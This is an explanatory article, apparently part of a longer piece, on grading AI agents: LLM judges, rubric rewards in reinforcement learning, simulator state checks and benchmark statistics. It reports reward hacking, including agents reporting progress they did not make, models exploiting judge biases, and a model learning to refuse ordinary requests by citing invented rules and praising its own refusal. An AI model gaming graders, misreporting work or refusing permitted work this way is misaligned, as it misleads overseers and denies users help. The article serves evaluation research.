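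For the hotel booking, the transcript should therefore include what the booking system returned after each call. A developer could also ask the judge separately whether each claim in the agent's reply is backed by a successful call. Mohammadi didn't test a separate check like this. Advani's checklist asked a similar question about required calls and had little effect, so the separate check would need testing before anyone relied on it.

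### When the agent's reasoning misleads the judge

Transcripts often include the agent's visible reasoning, which gives the judge another account of the work from the agent being graded. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) measures how much this account can change a verdict. The researchers collected 800 transcripts of web tasks and had a model rewrite the reasoning in failed trials to make them look more successful, for example by reporting progress the agent hadn't made. They left every action and screenshot unchanged, so the correct verdict for these trials was still failure.

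In one trial, the agent had to find a hot spring package starting on 30 March but clicked on 31 March. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, detected the error and marked the trial as a failure. When the agent's reasoning was rewritten to state that it had selected 30 March, the same judge marked the trial as a success.

The paper's summary reports that rewriting raised false passes by up to 90%, which is a relative increase. GPT-4o originally passed 29.2% of failed trials, and the most effective kind of rewriting added 27.3 percentage points, a relative increase of 94% that brought the rate to about 56%. Relative figures can make a more robust judge look worse. One kind of rewriting raised o4-mini's false-pass rate by 117%, but only from about 6% to 14%.

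Poor image recognition doesn't fully explain the effect. When GPT-4o received written descriptions of the screenshots instead of the images, false passes still rose by 17.5 points.

Judges may overrate an agent even when it fabricates nothing. In a separate test on 50 tasks, the researchers told one agent to report problems plainly and another to sound confident and treat problems as minor. Their true success rates were nearly the same, but the judges overestimated the confident agent's by 19.6 and 22.9 points. This test is closer to normal use, although the instructions could also have changed what the agents did.

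The researchers then tried several defences. In one, they told the judge not to trust the agent's reasoning blindly and to base its verdict on the actions and screenshots. The table shows how many points the rewritten reasoning added to the false-pass rate.

| Judge | Without warning | With warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.5 | 3 |
| o4-mini | 7.5 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 27 | 18 |
| Pixtral 12B | 36 | 32 |

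Having the judge first list the task's key requirements, like a short rubric, helped some models but was less consistent. Taking a majority vote of 32 GPT-4o verdicts instead of four reduced the rise in false passes from about 93% to 84%. These figures must also be relative, because a rate that starts at 29% can't rise by 93 percentage points. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more time to reason helped up to a point but didn't remove the effect.

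The defences also made judges reject more good work. Strong warnings, or removing the agent's reasoning, reduced by up to 30–40% the share of correct failure verdicts that the rewriting overturned, but lowered sensitivity by 10 to 20 points. The researchers suspect that the defences mainly make judges stricter, without making them better at telling real progress from fake.

Hiding the agent's reasoning may hurt a judge's performance less when the rest of the transcript is easy to follow. In a web task, the transcript may show only that the agent clicked button 147, and the judge may need the agent's explanation to know why. But a call to a medical record includes the patient and the test, and the system's response gives the result. In Ghafouri's experiment, adding the agent's reasoning to this information didn't improve the judges' overall performance, and it lowered their detection of misreported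 clinical values by 0.18.

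## What happens when a model is trained against a rubric

*Gaming the Judge* used a model to rewrite the agents' reasoning to mislead the judge. A model can also learn to mislead a judge without anyone asking it to, if its developers train it to score well. In *reinforcement learning*, a model makes many attempts at a task, a grader gives each one a score, or reward, and the training software adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. This works well for maths and programming, where code can check the answer. For open-ended work, developers increasingly use a rubric score as the reward. The experiments below train models to write replies, so they are closer to the bus report than to the hotel booking.

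### From a score to a changed model

One round of training against a rubric has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same request, often 16.
2. A judge marks each answer against the rubric for that request.
3. A formula turns the verdicts into one score per answer, usually the weighted share of criteria met.
4. The software compares the scores and makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

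For the last step, the studies below all use a method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). It gives each answer an *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

where r_i is the answer's score, and r̄ and σ_r are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for that request. Suppose four drafts of the bus report score 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7. Their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, so the model becomes more likely to write reports like the last one.

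The adjustment depends only on the score. If the judge credited the last draft with naming a charging site when it hadn't, training reinforces that draft anyway. But a criterion that the judge credits in all four drafts, rightly or wrongly, raises every score equally and doesn't change the adjustment. A judge that scores every draft too high by the same amount therefore does little harm here, but if it favors drafts with a particular feature, the model learns to produce that feature.

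### The gains claimed for rubric rewards

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model this way on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. Other models wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each question, guided by a reference answer. In the most successful version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one rating from 1 to 10. Compared with training on a judge's rating without a rubric, this raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Both are relative increases.

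A further experiment trained on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others:

| Training method | HealthBench score |
| --- | --- |
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Generated rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Generated rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

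Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method significantly beats a rating that uses a reference answer, but their table shows a difference of only 0.3 points. A reference answer helped about as much as a rubric did, and using both helped most.

In the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini was the judge both during training and in the HealthBench test. Some of the 31% gain could therefore come from answers that GPT-4o-mini scores higher but that aren't better. This can't easily explain the much smaller gain on the multiple-choice test. Chen and colleagues' survey of rubrics cites evidence that training on a mixture of checkable answers and rubric scores works better than training on either alone.

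### What a weak judge teaches

Mahmoud and colleagues, including Gunjal, measured how much of the improvement is real. They trained a similar Qwen model four times, on medical or science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers against the same rubrics, but its verdicts did not affect training. On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical verdicts and 76% of science verdicts. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both fields.

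Every 25 training steps, the researchers tested the model on 300 questions and looked for criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited at the previous check. The *exploitation rate* is the weighted share of these new credits that all three panel members reject:

$$E = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

where w_k is the weight of criterion k, N_k is 1 if the credit is new, and J_k is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. The sums cover every criterion for every question.

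Suppose the training judge newly credits a bus report with a recommendation (5 points), a ten-year cost estimate (3 points) and a charging site (2 points). All three panel members reject the cost estimate, but only two reject the charging site. The exploitation rate is 3/10, or 30%. The measure is conservative because it counts only items that all three members reject, which leaves out the charging site.

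| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, most of what the model was newly rewarded for was missing from its answers, according to the panel. The number of incorrect credits grew along with their rate, so the rate did not rise only because real improvements were running out. In larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate in medicine also began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

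The models trained with a weak judge still improved overall. The panel's score for the medical model rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising. On HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the grader, the same model rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 at step 450. The drop was about a fifth of the gain, though the paper's text puts it at a quarter. The model trained with the strong judge finished at 0.316.

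Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the graders with human experts on other answers. The unanimous panel reached a macro-F1 of about 0.80 in both medicine and science. GPT-OSS-120B alone also reached 0.80, while GPT-4o-mini reached 0.76 in medicine and 0.75 in science. The panel is therefore a reasonable check on the weak judge, but some of the 15–28% measured under the strong judge may just be disagreement between equally accurate graders.

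### Three recurring errors

The incorrect credits fall into three groups of similar size. The paper describes the errors without reference to any topic, so the examples here come from the bus report:

- *Accepting part of a requirement* (36%), as when a criterion asks for costs and a timetable and the report gives only the costs.
- *Treating something implied as stated* (35%). The criterion asks the report to explain why leasing is less risky than buying. The report recommends leasing, and the judge fills in the reason itself.
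- *Matching too loosely* (29%). The criterion asks for the cost of an electric bus over ten years. The report discusses the cost of electric buses in general.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign of general limits in how models check rubrics. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because some of the similarity could come from the models used to classify the errors. GPT-5.4 described each error, and a smaller model from the same family sorted them.

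### A warning from the model's own probabilities

Three frontier models are an expensive way to monitor training. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a signal that needs no other judge, the *self-internalization gap*. The model being trained writes ten answers to each question with the rubric in its instructions. The software then measures how probable the model finds those same answers with the rubric and without it:

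$$\Delta = \text{average of } (\ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}})$$

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token. If every token had a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without, Δ would be ln 0.4 − ln 0.5, or −0.22. As the model learns to write unprompted what it would write if it had the rubric, Δ moves towards zero.

Within each of the four runs, Δ correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. Under the weak judges, Δ peaked in the middle of training, within 100 steps of the panel score's peak, and then stalled or reversed. The weak judge's score could not be used to detect this peak because it was still at or near its highest at the end of training. The practical benefit of using Δ was modest. Across three model sizes, stopping at the peak of Δ gave a panel score at most 0.13% below the best, while relying on the training judge gave one 0.45% to 1.81% below.

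The method compares the model with and without the rubric, so it can't show whether the rubric itself is a poor guide to quality. With the strong judges, Δ kept improving until the end of training, but on the medical questions other judges preferred the original model's answers to those of the final model.

### Better by the rubric, worse without it

For that comparison, the three panel models judged pairs of answers to 500 medical questions, one from the original model and one from the model trained with the strong judge. With the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated each answer from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

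| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Training with a stronger judge reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. In a version of this test with GPT-5.4 alone, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points respectively.

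However, the judges without a rubric had instructions that listed the qualities in the table and required them to count false claims and to rank a long answer with several errors below a shorter accurate one. These instructions are sensible for medical advice, but they make long answers more likely to lose. No humans compared the answers. On HealthBench questions, the same trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points.

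Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is what the rubrics reward. They had a model sort 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% went to the absence of faults. A rubric's author can list the facts a good answer should mention, but not every way an answer could be wrong or tedious. The easiest way to raise a score is therefore to add material. The city's agent could write about every charging standard and append a page of general cautions without losing any points.

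The model's behaviour fits this explanation. During training, the share of presence criteria it met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any answer, had the largest gain of any category, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. When the researchers followed individual questions through training, meeting more presence criteria correlated with longer answers (0.53) and more incorrect claims (0.20), but hardly at all with the proportion of claims that were incorrect. The answers therefore seem to contain more errors mainly because they contain more claims.

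Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational, and point out that the effects are weaker on HealthBench, where absence criteria carry 22.5% of the weight. But the model never trained on HealthBench's rubrics, so that weighting can't explain why the model's overall rating fell less there. A proper test, which they leave for future work, would train two models on the same questions but give one of them rubrics with more weight on faults.

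### Planting a bias in the judge

Real judges have many biases at once, and nobody knows in advance which of them a model will find. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, get around this by adding a bias of their own. In their test environment, CHERRL, the reward is

$$r = r_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

where r_clean is an ordinary judge's rubric score and b is 1 if a second judge detects a chosen feature in the answer. The feature is either certain words, a phrase of blessing, praise for the answer itself, or a particular format. If the total reward keeps rising while the clean score stalls or falls, the model is collecting the bonus at the expense of the task.

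The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model eight times, once for each combination of the four features and two task sets, HealthBench and VerInstruct (an instruction-following set). The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. The odds ratio in the table measures how strongly each feature was associated with good answers in the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means that good answers had the feature more often than poor ones.

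| Feature | Tasks | Odds ratio | Exploitation begins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blessing | HealthBench | 1.02 | step 68 |
| Certain words | HealthBench | 0.91 | step 91 |
| Certain words | VerInstruct | 1.09 | step 116 |
| Format | VerInstruct | 0.86 | step 301 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | step 460 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 0.53 | step 478 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that a model finds a bias sooner when the favoured feature already tends to accompany good work. This is plausible, although there were only six runs and the features also differed in other ways. Training on the clean score would make such a feature more common, which gives the model more chances to earn the bonus. The researchers suspect that in the two runs without exploitation, the model produced the feature by chance too rarely. If so, a short training run can look safe only because the model has not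 yet found the judge's bias.

Models that exploited the bonus also lost some of their ability. The original model scored 42.8 on HealthBench. Training without a planted bias raised the score to 47.4, while the model that learned to praise itself fell to 36.1. A half-point bonus is cruder than most real biases, so these runs are better evidence of how exploitation develops than of how common it is.

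Wang and colleagues also built an agent that reads the training logs and estimates when exploitation began. The logs include the answers and total scores but not the separate bonus. The agent's estimates were off by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors that examined each step on its own detected nothing in three of the six runs. All six runs contained exploitation, so these figures don't measure false alarms.

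### When the second judge is fooled too

Mahmoud's panel and CHERRL's clean score rely on a grader that the model hasn't learned to fool. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) show how that can fail. They treated one model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality and trained smaller Qwen judges to imitate its scores. The scores ran from 0 to 9 and followed general rules instead of a list of criteria. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others were trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and reasoned before scoring. The researchers then trained three other models against each type of judge.

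Models trained with judges that didn't reason followed a familiar pattern. They reached almost perfect scores from their training judge, while their scores from the standard judge eventually fell. Larger judges only delayed the drop. With the reasoning judges, both scores rose together, and the standard judge's scores climbed steeply after 700 to 1,000 steps, so training appeared to succeed.

The researchers then read more than 100 answers from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The model had learned to consistently refuse ordinary requests, cite an invented rule that forbade them, and add a passage that assessed the refusal as correct. The standard judge kept giving such answers high scores even after the researchers rewrote its instructions several times to warn it about the trick.

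The trick also worked on an unrelated judge. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from another model, the Llama model scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% on hard prompts. A version trained against a judge that compares pairs of answers scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3. The other two models did not reach the same level, so training against a reasoning judge doesn't always produce a trick that works on other judges.

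A refusal passed even though it contained none of the work the user asked for. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports a similar but cruder weakness, in which judges that compare an answer with a reference solution sometimes accept text that contains no answer.

Liu and colleagues also gave rubrics to a judge that didn't reason. With the rubrics, it agreed with the standard judge slightly more closely than the best reasoning judge did (0.897 against 0.893, where 1 is perfect). But the model trained against this judge still ended up with high scores from it and low scores from the standard judge. So a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is a poor guide to what a model will learn from it, because training produces answers that the fixed set doesn't contain.

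### How much the remedies help

Using a stronger judge during training had the largest measured effect in these studies. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, it cut incorrect credits to about a seventh and prevented most of the late decline on HealthBench. A stronger judge costs substantially more to run, since it has to mark every answer at every training step, and it can't penalise faults that the rubric leaves out.

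*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the cheap judge but varies which criteria count. At each training step, the software ignores a random 30% or 50% of a rubric's criteria, the same ones for every answer to that question. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion then earns nothing whenever that criterion is dropped. Suppose one answer leads another by 6 points because of a single criterion, and the software drops each criterion with probability one half. The lead is 6 points half the time and zero the other half. If the lead instead comes from six criteria worth 1 point each, it is between 2 and 4 points 78% of the time. Both leads average 3 points, but the broader one gives a steadier signal. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not as an established explanation.

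The experiment used GPT-4o-mini as the judge to train Qwen models of three sizes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 provided a stronger check, on questions from outside the training set. The table shows the average score Sonnet gave late in training, over steps 400 to 600.

| Model size and field | Full rubric | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 billion, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
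| 4 billion, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

No average in the table is worse with dropout, and most are better. But nearly every figure comes from a single run. In one of the few repeats, the 4-billion-parameter medical model trained with 50% dropout scored 23.1, down from 26.2 in the first run and no better than with the full rubric.

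Dropout also slows the decline but doesn't stop it. By step 600, the large science model had fallen 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric, and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Its peak with the full rubric was 67.5, about 10 points above the 57.4 it scored late in training with dropout. A developer who could run occasional checks with a stronger judge would have gained more by stopping at the peak than by using dropout, although Liu and colleagues show that such checks can also fail.

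The choice of which criteria to drop may matter too. If two criteria are nearly the same and only one is dropped, the other still rewards the same trick. Dropping similar criteria together improved late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, but the 2.8 comes from the 4-billion-parameter medical model, where an earlier pair of runs had shown the opposite result. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separate the current answers did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged (27.0 against 28.2 for the large medical model). Yang and colleagues suspect that this weighting concentrates training on the criteria the model is learning to exploit.

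Another option is to revise the rubric during training. A fixed rubric reflects the faults its author expected, but a model can develop new ones as it trains. Mahmoud and colleagues cite methods that compare pairs of the model's answers during training and turn the differences into new criteria. If the bus reports became repetitive, for example, a new criterion could deduct points for repetition. A simpler version adds a fixed set of penalties for known tricks, such as answers that assess themselves. Revision addresses the gap that a stronger judge leaves open, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not test it, and none of the other researchers discussed here measured how much it reduces exploitation. It also requires a person or a model to detect the new fault, and in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the standard judge failed to detect the refusals even after warnings about them.

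## How a simulator's records supply the score

With a simulator, a developer can grade some tasks without a judge that the agent's text could mislead. The developer sets a starting state, lets the agent act through a set of tools, then runs code that reads the final recorded state. The hotel agent can write anything to the guest, but only a successful tool call changes the booking.

The final state is reliable evidence about a trial only if no other trial could have affected it. Microsoft's ThinkingBox therefore starts each trial with new server processes and the same initial records, even when several trials run in parallel. The agent sees ordinary tool results, and the grader collects the full records through calls that the agent can't make.

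### A state check on the hotel booking

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, used this method to grade customer-service agents. Applied to the hotel request, with the records from Microsoft's version of the task, it has five steps:

1. The *starting database* contains the booking, with an empty special requests field, and an open support ticket.
2. The task's author lists the *reference actions*, which are the changes a correct agent would make. One adds "Quiet room away from elevators and ice machines" to the booking. The other marks the ticket as solved.
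3. Software carries out these actions on a fresh copy of the starting database, which produces the *expected final database*.
4. The agent works on another copy. When the conversation ends, code compares this copy with the expected one.
5. Code also searches the agent's replies for required words, such as "subject to availability".

The score is

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

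where r_action is 1 if the databases match and r_output is 1 if the replies contain the required words. Otherwise they are 0, so the agent has to get both right.

| What the agent does | Database | Words | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changes both records and says the room is subject to availability | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives the same reply but changes nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Changes both records and also upgrades the guest to a suite | 0 | 1 | 0 |
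| Changes both records and says the hotel can't guarantee the room | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Look-ups leave the database unchanged, so their number and order don't affect the score. The last row is a false fail, which is why Microsoft uses a judge for this part of the check. In tau-bench, the required words can be exact amounts of money, which there are fewer ways to rephrase.

Microsoft compares the databases by their *hashes*, short codes that software computes from the complete contents. Any difference in the contents produces a different code. Even a comma that the agent typed after "Quiet room" would change the code, unless the software had standardised the text first. The method therefore suits dates and order numbers better than free text.

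### One correct final state

Comparing a trial with a single expected database is fair only if the task has a single correct result. Yao and colleagues write the simulated customer's instructions to ensure this. In one retail task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. A correct agent returns the bottle and tells her the two amounts, $54.04 and $41.64. To find ambiguous instructions, the researchers ran each retail task more than 40 times and examined those with low success rates.

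In 2024, GPT-4o passed about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. By August 2026, the retail tasks had become a poor way to compare leading models, at least in small samples. Hsu and Lu (2026), in *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve*, ran four models, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol, three times each on 18 retail tasks. When the agent had all the tools itself, as in tau-bench, none of the six pairs of models differed clearly. When the agent had to get the same work done by six simulated colleagues with different tools, five of the six pairs did. The final state was scored the same way in both versions, so the check could still separate the models once the task was harder.

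The successor, tau2-bench, keeps the database comparison for airline and retail tasks. According to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), a trial passes only if the database is correct and the agent has given the customer all the essential information.

### Conditions instead of a reference state

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses a different design for its telecom tasks. The simulated customer has a phone with its own settings, and the agent has to help the customer fix the phone. At the end, code checks stated conditions, called *assertions*, such as whether the phone's service is connected.

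Software builds these tasks from small faults. Each fault comes with code that creates it, tool calls that repair it and an assertion that tests the repair. Combining these faults produces 2,285 tasks, of which the benchmark uses 114. For each task, the software confirms that the assertions hold after all the repairs and that the task isn't solved before then.

GPT-4.1 passed 34% of tau2-bench's telecom tasks in 2025. In Advani's 2026 collection of trials, which covers all three of the benchmark's domains, agents passed about 82%. The figures cover different sets of tasks, but agents probably have less room to improve on tau2-bench than they once did.

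AppWorld, another benchmark from 2024, uses assertions for all its tasks. According to *ProST* (2025), AppWorld has 750 tasks in simulated versions of nine apps, including Gmail, Venmo and Spotify. A typical task takes about ten calls to the apps, and people wrote the assertions about the final database by hand. Researchers still use AppWorld. Advani, for example, used it to test judges.

Assertions are useful when several results are correct. Suppose the hotel guest asks to move to any free room on a higher floor, and three rooms qualify. Three databases are then correct, and one assertion can accept them all. But that assertion would also pass an agent that moved the guest and cancelled her breakfast. Comparing the result with a complete reference database would catch the cancellation automatically, while a list of assertions needs an extra one to check that nothing else has changed. AppWorld's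 tests include checks of this kind. *STAGE-Claw* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 40 everyday computer tasks, also requires the agent to preserve relevant existing records.

Both designs inherit any mistake in the reference actions or the assertions.

### A score with no upper limit

Vending-Bench 2 scores an agent by the money in its bank account after one simulated year of running a vending machine. The task has no correct final state. The agent starts with $500, finds suppliers, negotiates by email, pays for stock, restocks the machine and sets prices. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI benchmarks, lists the difficulties as daily fees, adversarial suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds.

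Andon Labs built the original *Vending-Bench* (2025) to test whether agents stay coherent over long periods. Each step was simple, but performance often deteriorated as the run went on. The table combines the top of the *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard with the results in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), both from Andon Labs, as they stood in late September 2026. Each figure is an average of five or six runs.

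| Model | Final balance |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |

Claude Opus 4.6 led in February with just over $8,000, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. The best score therefore almost doubled in about seven months.

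A bank balance has no fixed maximum, unlike a pass rate, so it's hard to tell whether $15,515 is good. Andon Labs estimates that good play would earn about $63,000. This assumes that the player sells the most profitable product the models had found, buys it at half price, and uses the first 60 days of sales data to find the best arrangement for the machine. That comes to $206 a day for 302 days.

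Epoch AI concludes that the top models achieve only a small fraction of skilled-human performance. GPT-6 Astra's balance is about a quarter of the $63,000 estimated for a skilled human, but that estimate is a calculation, and no person has earned that much in the simulator. Andon Labs calls its assumptions conservative, partly because people have negotiated free goods from its real machines, but simulated suppliers may be harder to bargain with.

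*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) has a firmer standard of comparison. Its agents run a simulated software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million, and a simple rule-based program plays the same game. No model finishes with as much money as the program. This shows that a better result is possible under the simulator's rules, but not how well a person would do.

### Luck and repeated runs

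A final balance reflects luck as well as skill. Suppose two agents place the same sensible order in spring, but one agent's supplier takes the money and goes out of business. That agent then has less cash for stock, so it sells less and has less to spend on the next order, which can keep its balance lower for the rest of the year.

If the balance varies between runs with a standard deviation of σ, the average of n independent runs has a standard error of

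$$SE = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

If an agent's scores had a standard deviation of $2,000, a single run would typically differ from its long-run average by about $2,000, and an average of five runs by about $900. The difference between two such agents' five-run averages would have a standard error of about $1,260, so a gap below roughly $2,500 could easily be chance. Lowering that threshold to $1,000 would take about 31 runs per agent.

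The leaderboard gives margins of ±$2,094 for Claude Opus 5 and ±$1,181 for Opus 4.7. Their average scores differ by only $245, which is too little to show which model is better, whether the margins are standard deviations of single runs or standard errors of the averages. GPT-6 Astra's lead of $4,333 over Opus 5 is stronger evidence of a real difference. It is about four standard errors if the margins are standard deviations, but slightly less than two if they are standard errors.

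Chen and colleagues ran each model three times in CEO-BENCH. Three models finished above $1 million in their best runs, but even the strongest failed to make a profit consistently. Ranking models by their best run favours those whose results vary more. If balances are normally distributed, the best of three runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the model's mean, so the gap is larger for a model with a wider spread.

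Developers can also control some of the luck. CEO-BENCH uses a separate stream of random numbers for each part of the simulator. With the same random seed, market research always reveals new customer groups in the same order, whatever else the agent does. Two agents can then be compared under more similar circumstances, which makes the difference between their scores less noisy.

Chen and colleagues criticise Vending-Bench because a language model plays the suppliers and can reward an agent's unrealistic promises. More runs can't remove this bias because it is present in all of them.

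Pass/fail checks need repeated trials too. Yao and colleagues introduced *pass^k*, the chance that an agent passes all of k trials at the same task. If it passes c of n trials, the estimate for that task is

$$\text{pass}^{k} = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

and the benchmark averages this over its tasks. An agent that passes three of four trials has a pass^2 of 3/6, or 50%, because only three of the six possible pairs of trials contain no failure. The older measure, *pass@k*, is the chance of at least one pass in k trials.

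Microsoft ran 20 trials of every ThinkingBox task:

| Model | Average pass rate | Tasks passed at least once in 20 | Tasks passed all 20 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.9% | 70.0% | 13.8% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 37.7% | 84.2% | 3.2% |

A single trial per task would have made Opus and Kimi look equal. Kimi completes more of the tasks at least once, but the number of tasks Opus completes on every trial is more than four times Kimi's. A hotel would probably prefer Opus, because the hotel can't run each guest's booking 20 times and keep the best attempt.

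### What the records catch

Liang and colleagues tested whether agents find it harder to make changes than to describe them. In the normal version of STAGE-Claw, agents work with a real calendar, email, reminders, notes and files, and code checks what has changed. In a second version of the same 40 tasks, the agent only writes out the changes it would make. Scores are out of 100.

| Model | Real changes | Described changes |
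| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 59.78 | 66.71 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 59.74 | 64.57 |

Both models score higher when they only have to describe the work. Liang and colleagues conclude that grading the text alone overestimates what agents can do. But most of the difference comes from seven *execution failures* among the 80 combinations of model and task, with an average gap of 77 points. The benchmark runs on real operating systems, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that permissions and unstable software can affect the scores. Some of these failures may therefore not be the agent's fault.

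Another 13 combinations had a *real-state gap*, averaging 14 points. This raises the average score across all 80 combinations by only about 2 points. Together, the two causes add more than the overall difference of about 6 points, so the remaining combinations must have scored slightly lower on average in the described version. Chance may explain some of that, because the main comparison ran each task only once.

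ThinkingBox's results show what goes wrong before a state check fails. Microsoft assigned each failed trial to one main category. On average, the agent didn't recover from a tool error or unsuccessful look-up in 77.5% of failed trials. It made a wrong change in 12.1%, and the main problem was its reply in 7.9%. In the remaining 2.5%, it looked things up but never attempted the necessary change.

The hotel agent that changes nothing and reports success therefore shows clearly why state checks matter, but it is probably not a typical failure. Agents usually attempt the work and get stuck. The categories don't show how often agents concealed this in their final message. Advani's count of false claims shows this for tau2-bench, but the count was possible only because state checks had already identified the failures.

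### Checking how the agent found its answer

The hotel agent could read a stranger's booking and still pass, because look-ups don't change a database. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) adds a check on the searches an agent makes and the documents it opens.

In one of Flynt's examples, the agent must answer whether an employee called Morgan could have known on 5 March that a customer was likely to leave. A report from 12 March names the customer. An agent that relies on that report has used information Morgan couldn't have had, even if its answer is right. GroundEval compares the agent's log with a written contract, which sets the cut-off date, the documents each role can access, and the places the agent must search. Software drafts the contract from an observed run, and a person corrects it.

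Each trial gets one score for the answer and one for the route, and a penalty for breaking the rules:

$$S = (w_a S_{\text{answer}} + w_t S_{\text{route}})(1 - v)^2$$

where v is the rate of violations across the agent's tool calls. For questions about what someone could have known, the weights are 0.4 for the answer and 0.6 for the route. An agent with a perfect answer, a route score of 0.5 and a violation rate of 25% gets (0.4 + 0.3) × 0.75², or 0.39.

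In Flynt's main case, the question was whether a page existed in a company's internal wiki. The agent said it didn't, without opening the page that would have proved it wrong. GroundEval scored the answer zero, while two judge models scored it 0.90 and 0.85. However, the judges saw only the question and the answer. In Ghafouri's experiment, judges did far better when they had the full transcript.

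The agent's answer was also wrong, so a simple answer key would have caught it, as it would have in Flynt's other two worked examples. None of the three shows a right answer that came from forbidden evidence, the case where checking how the agent reached its answer matters most. In one example, the agent opened documents that the employee's role couldn't access and committed seven violations, yet the reported final score includes no penalty for them.

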